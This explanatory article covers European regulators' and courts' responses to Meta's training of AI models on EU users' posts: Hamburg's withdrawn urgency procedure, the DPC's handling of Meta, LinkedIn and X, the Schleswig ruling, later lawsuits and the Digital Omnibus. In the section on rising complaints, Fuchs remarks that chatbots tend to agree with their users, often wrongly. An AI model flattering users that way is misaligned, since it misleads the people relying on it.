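Hamburg's case would have been stronger than its 2021 one. Meta had announced which posts it would use and when, so the EDPB would not have had to guess what the company was doing. Hamburg could also have shown urgency more easily, because training was about to start and nobody could remove the posts from the model afterwards. But Hamburg lacked a final finding that Meta was breaking the law, which Norway had in 2023. Its argument about historical data was contested, and the EDPB had accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis for AI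 training in an earlier opinion. A refusal was more likely, though nobody knows how the other authorities would have voted.

After a refusal, Meta could have used the German posts in a later round of training. The order would then have given users three more months to object or to make old posts private. The extra time would have helped them, though it would have done less for people who appear in other users' photographs.

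An unjustified ban would have delayed Meta and given it some extra work, because it would have had to separate older German posts from the rest. Semjon Rens, Meta's public policy director for the German-speaking countries, argued before the Cologne hearing that stopping the training would weaken German companies that build on Llama and fragment the single market. The argument about fragmentation applies to any national order, while the one about German companies has less force against an order that would have delayed only some of the data for three months. If the training was unlawful, however, letting it begin caused an intrusion that no later judgment could fully reverse.

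Fuchs had reasons to expect defeat, but losing at the EDPB might have left Hamburg no worse off than withdrawing did. In 2021, the board refused Hamburg's request but still told the DPC to investigate, whereas in 2025 Hamburg withdrew without asking the board for anything. This difference is a good reason to use an emergency power even when the outcome is uncertain. Hamburg could also have gone directly to the board under Article 66 without issuing an order, but its annual report mentions only the route that begins with a national measure.

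In the same report, HmbBfDI criticised the limits of interim court proceedings. It wrote that the prospect of winning later in full proceedings or before the EU Court of Justice was of little use, because the data of millions of users had irrevocably entered the model. The same objection applies to the EU-wide evaluation, in favour of which HmbBfDI had given up its own order.

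## What later supervision and court cases settled

Hamburg dropped its urgency procedure so that the European authorities could assess Meta's training together. By December 2026 they had published no such assessment, and no court was known to have ruled on the training in full proceedings. The Hamburg office (HmbBfDI) confirmed in its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025* (2026), that Meta started training on EU data in May 2025. Web pages that still say Meta may not do so are out of date.

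### The report that was due in October 2025

When the Hamburg office closed its annual report on 31 December 2025, the evaluation of safeguards that the DPC had required Meta to provide in October was still not available. Hamburg had also expected the DPC to carry out its own comprehensive review, which went beyond what the DPC had publicly promised.

The deadline has since become open-ended. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025*, published in 2026, Meta must submit its report once it has completed a training run with European data. The Commission did not explain the change or say whether Meta had completed a run, and there has been no public sign of Meta's report since.

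This is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's statement that the data of millions of users had already entered the model for good. If Meta had finished a model by the end of 2025, its report was due. A training run may still have been under way, which could fit Hamburg's statement because posts start to influence a model's parameters long before training ends. The new timing makes some sense for testing output filters, which requires a finished model, but an evaluation at that stage comes too late for users who wanted their posts kept out.

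The DPC also wrote that it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of personal data for training. Hamburg had treated the DPC's statement of May 2025 as a ruling in Meta's favour, and Computer Weekly called the outcome a regulatory approval. The DPC says it will use further powers if necessary, but the other authorities still have no draft decision to object to.

### How the DPC treated LinkedIn and X

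LinkedIn told the DPC in March 2025 that it wanted to start training its own generative models on members' data in early November. The DPC made recommendations, as it had with Meta, and LinkedIn then reduced the kinds of data it would use and the period they would come from. It also added filters for certain pages and groups where people share sensitive information, including trade union content. LinkedIn has to report within five months of starting, a firmer deadline than Meta's.

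Fuchs had objected to the older posts in Meta's training data, but the DPC lists no cut to them comparable to LinkedIn's. It did not explain the difference or publish LinkedIn's cut-off date. Still, the LinkedIn case makes it harder to argue that a large network cannot leave out older material.

In April 2025, the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of European users' data to train generative models. Such an inquiry can lead to a draft decision, which was missing in Meta's case. The DPC probably treated the companies differently largely because X had started training without properly informing its users, whereas Meta had gone to the DPC first. Meta's cooperation may have spared it an inquiry, but it also left Hamburg and the other authorities without a formal say.

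### The Schleswig ruling

A month after training began, a Dutch consumer foundation made the next attempt to stop Meta, applying for an injunction at the higher regional court in Schleswig, Germany, on 27 June 2025. Tar (2025), in *Meta sees German injunction bid over AI training rejected in privacy case*, identified the applicant as SOMI. The foundation asked the court to bar Meta from training on public posts without consent and, separately, from using special category data without explicit consent. The judges consulted Fuchs and rejected the application on 12 August.

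The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) rejected SOMI's application for an interim injunction because SOMI had waited too long. German courts generally expect an applicant to file within about a month of learning that an infringement is coming. The court counted from Meta's announcement on 14 April, so the month ended before training began. The consumer centre had applied in Cologne on 12 May, just in time. HmbBfDI later attributed the Schleswig result to training having already started, but by the court's count, even an application on 26 May, before training started, would probably have been late.

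SOMI argued that it had understood the extent of the plan only at the Cologne hearing on 22 May, when it became clear that Meta would also use the data for AI outside its platforms. The judges replied that Meta had announced training for "our AI models" and that a specialised consumer group should have known about Llama. They would have allowed more time for a good reason, but SOMI gave none. They added that SOMI had itself contributed to any infringement by waiting.

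This rule makes it risky to leave such a case to the supervisory authorities. The DPC published its statement on 21 May, a week after the month had run out, so a consumer group that waited for it could lose its chance of an injunction.

The delay decided the case, but the judges also commented on the data. They thought it obvious that the training would include information about children, teenagers and people without accounts, because adults write about them and post pictures of them. The training also covered the public pages of kindergartens and trade unions, since adults run them. The judges did not think de-identification reliably removed such data. Meta had conceded that its model could output personal data about private individuals, though it considered this extremely unlikely. From this the judges concluded that the data must be in both the model and the training set.

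The Schleswig judges also rejected the comparison with search engines that had led the Cologne judges to conclude that the ban on processing sensitive data applied only after a removal request. They pointed out that people can look themselves up in a search engine but cannot all find out whether they are in a training set. They thought Article 9 in principle prohibited Meta from using sensitive data that a user had posted about someone without an account, and without that person's consent, and that no balancing of interests could justify such use. On this view, if a friend posted a photo of such a person at a religious service, Meta could not use it even if the person never complained.

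Fuchs had told the court that such data made a breach of Article 9 likely, and the judges agreed. According to HmbBfDI, they also made clear at the hearing that they only partly shared Cologne's view of the legal basis. SOMI claimed that Meta was training on data from its advertising partners, but Meta denied this and the judges found the denial plausible.

The word "confirms" in PPC Land's *German court confirms Meta AI training includes children's data despite protections* is somewhat too strong. The judges drew their conclusions from Meta's announcement and court submissions, without examining the training data. They dismissed the application as inadmissible, so their remarks do not bind other courts, but the remarks do show that the Cologne reasoning might not survive full proceedings.

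### Who has gone to court since

PwC's *Verwendung personenbezogener Daten zum KI-Training verstößt laut OLG Köln nicht gegen DMA* explains that nobody could appeal the Cologne ruling to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, because German law excludes such appeals in interim cases. To take the case further, the consumer centre would have to bring a main action. Its lawyer Christine Steffen told Computer Weekly in 2025 that the centre was still considering this, and no later filing by the centre has become public.

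noyb had threatened an EU-wide injunction in its letter of May 2025. In its own list of collective actions, noyb still describes the case against Meta as "planned", in either Austria or Ireland, with no court or filing date. The same list includes a case filed in June 2026 against another company.

In February 2026, SOMI announced a collective action in Germany seeking damages for users and better safeguards for adults and minors, according to MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026). SOMI bases the action on the GDPR, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms). It also objects to what it calls the "addictive design" of Meta's chatbot. The case could be the first in which a court fully examines the training.

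SOMI first has to show that it can bring the claims. In May 2026 a higher court in Berlin dismissed an association's data protection suit against X as inadmissible, according to MTR Legal's *Class action against "X" for data protection violations not admissible*. The judges dealt mainly with how far an association can pursue such claims through a collective action. Their ruling does not decide SOMI's case, but Meta will probably raise similar objections.

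Fuchs told Computer Weekly he was "quite sure" the EU Court of Justice would eventually decide the matter. There is no known referral to that court on whether the GDPR allows Meta's training. In September 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice was about to refer a different dispute over AI training, between a photographer and the dataset provider Laion. According to Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, that case is about copyright, so it is unlikely to settle what legitimate interest covers.

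### A green light for other companies?

Fuchs, who still wanted the training stopped, told Computer Weekly that the Cologne ruling concerned Meta "very precisely". But he expected it to encourage other companies, because if even Meta could rely on legitimate interest, many of them probably could too.

HmbBfDI made the criticism more sharply in its annual report. It wrote that emergency proceedings leave little room to examine complicated data protection questions, and that matters such as urgency can push those questions aside. This gave a false appearance of legitimacy (*Scheinlegitimität*), it said, to processing that experts seriously doubt is lawful, at least on this scale.

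The charge fits the Cologne court better than the Schleswig court, where the judges openly voiced doubts. The Hamburg authority also contributed to the impression it criticised. Within a week in May 2025, the DPC let the plan proceed, a court refused to stop it and Fuchs dropped his urgency procedure. A company following the news could easily have taken this for approval.

Some in the AI industry welcomed the outcome for much the same reason Fuchs worried about it. Ivan Yamshchikov, co-founder of the AI company Pleias, expected more investment from American firms and saw a "green flag" for European ones. Peter Sarlin, head of the Finnish company SiloAI, was pleased that Brussels was turning from regulation to growth, though he blamed Europe's fragmented capital markets for holding companies back.

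Before the Cologne hearing, Meta's policy director Semjon Rens argued that EU regulation had delayed the company's most advanced Llama model in Europe by six to 18 months and limited what it could do. Meanwhile, companies in the United States and India were using it. He suggested that if Meta could not train on European data, German companies would have to build on AI shaped by the English-speaking world.

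A delay of that length does hurt companies that want to use the model, although the estimate is Meta's own. The argument about language is a good reason to train on some European text, but it does not show that Meta needs posts from 2010 as well as newer ones. Pleias itself built a large multilingual collection of open data, so social networks are not the only source, though they are probably better for dialect and everyday speech.

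Fuchs did not accept that confusing regulation was holding European AI companies back, but the general counsel of one large European AI company told Computer Weekly anonymously that it was. The lawyer said American companies go ahead in a grey area and ask for forgiveness later, while the lawyer's own company stays out. The events of 2025 offer such a company little security, because neither the DPC nor a court in full proceedings has declared the training lawful. Gretchen Scott, a lawyer at Goodwin, called the outcome good news for the industry but thought the legal basis would stay uncertain until the EU Court of Justice ruled.

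### Rising complaints in Hamburg

More people asked the authorities for help while companies were calling for lighter rules. HmbBfDI received over 4,200 data protection complaints in 2025, a record and over 60% more than in 2024. Complaints about social networks almost tripled.

In his foreword, Fuchs gave reasons other than protest against AI training for the rise in complaints. Chatbots help people write complaints and tell them that data protection authorities exist. They also tend to agree with their users, often wrongly. Fuchs thought that AI and the general spread of digital services explained the trend but not the sudden jump, which he blamed largely on poor customer service. Even very large companies make it complicated to delete an account, and their automated support keeps sending people back to where they started.

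The DPC in Dublin also had an increase in new cases, receiving 16,160, 45% more than in 2024. It too noticed that many people were using AI to make complaints. Its case count includes requests for advice, so it is not directly comparable with Hamburg's.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission wants to reduce the legal uncertainty through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital legislation that it proposed in November 2025. One amendment would state in the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. They would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, who would have an unconditional right to object. Another amendment would create a limited exception for special category data that remain in a training set despite a company's efforts to keep them out.

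The first change would confirm that AI training can be a legitimate interest, which Fuchs had already accepted in Cologne. It would not settle whether Meta may use a post from 2015, because users' expectations would still be weighed against that interest. The exception for sensitive data could help Meta more, because the Cologne judges had only inferred such an exception and the Schleswig judges doubted that one existed.

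HmbBfDI agreed that the relationship between AI and the GDPR needed clarifying, but criticised the Commission for putting permissions for AI training into both the GDPR and the AI Act. Hamburg wanted them only in the AI Act, since the GDPR is meant to apply to all technologies alike, and feared that having them in both would create new uncertainty. It also thought the proposed new definition of personal data was too fundamental a change for a package meant to cut bureaucracy. It would have preferred stricter rules for high-risk processing, especially by companies with market power, and more relief where the risks are low.

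The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. In the annual report of the EDPB (2026), its chair, Anu Talus, wrote that simplification must not amount to deregulation. Meta welcomed the package at a meeting with the EDPS that spring, according to a summary by the EDPS (2026). At that point the amendments still needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Even if they become law, a court would probably have to apply the GDPR as it stood in May 2025 to a claim about the training that began that month.
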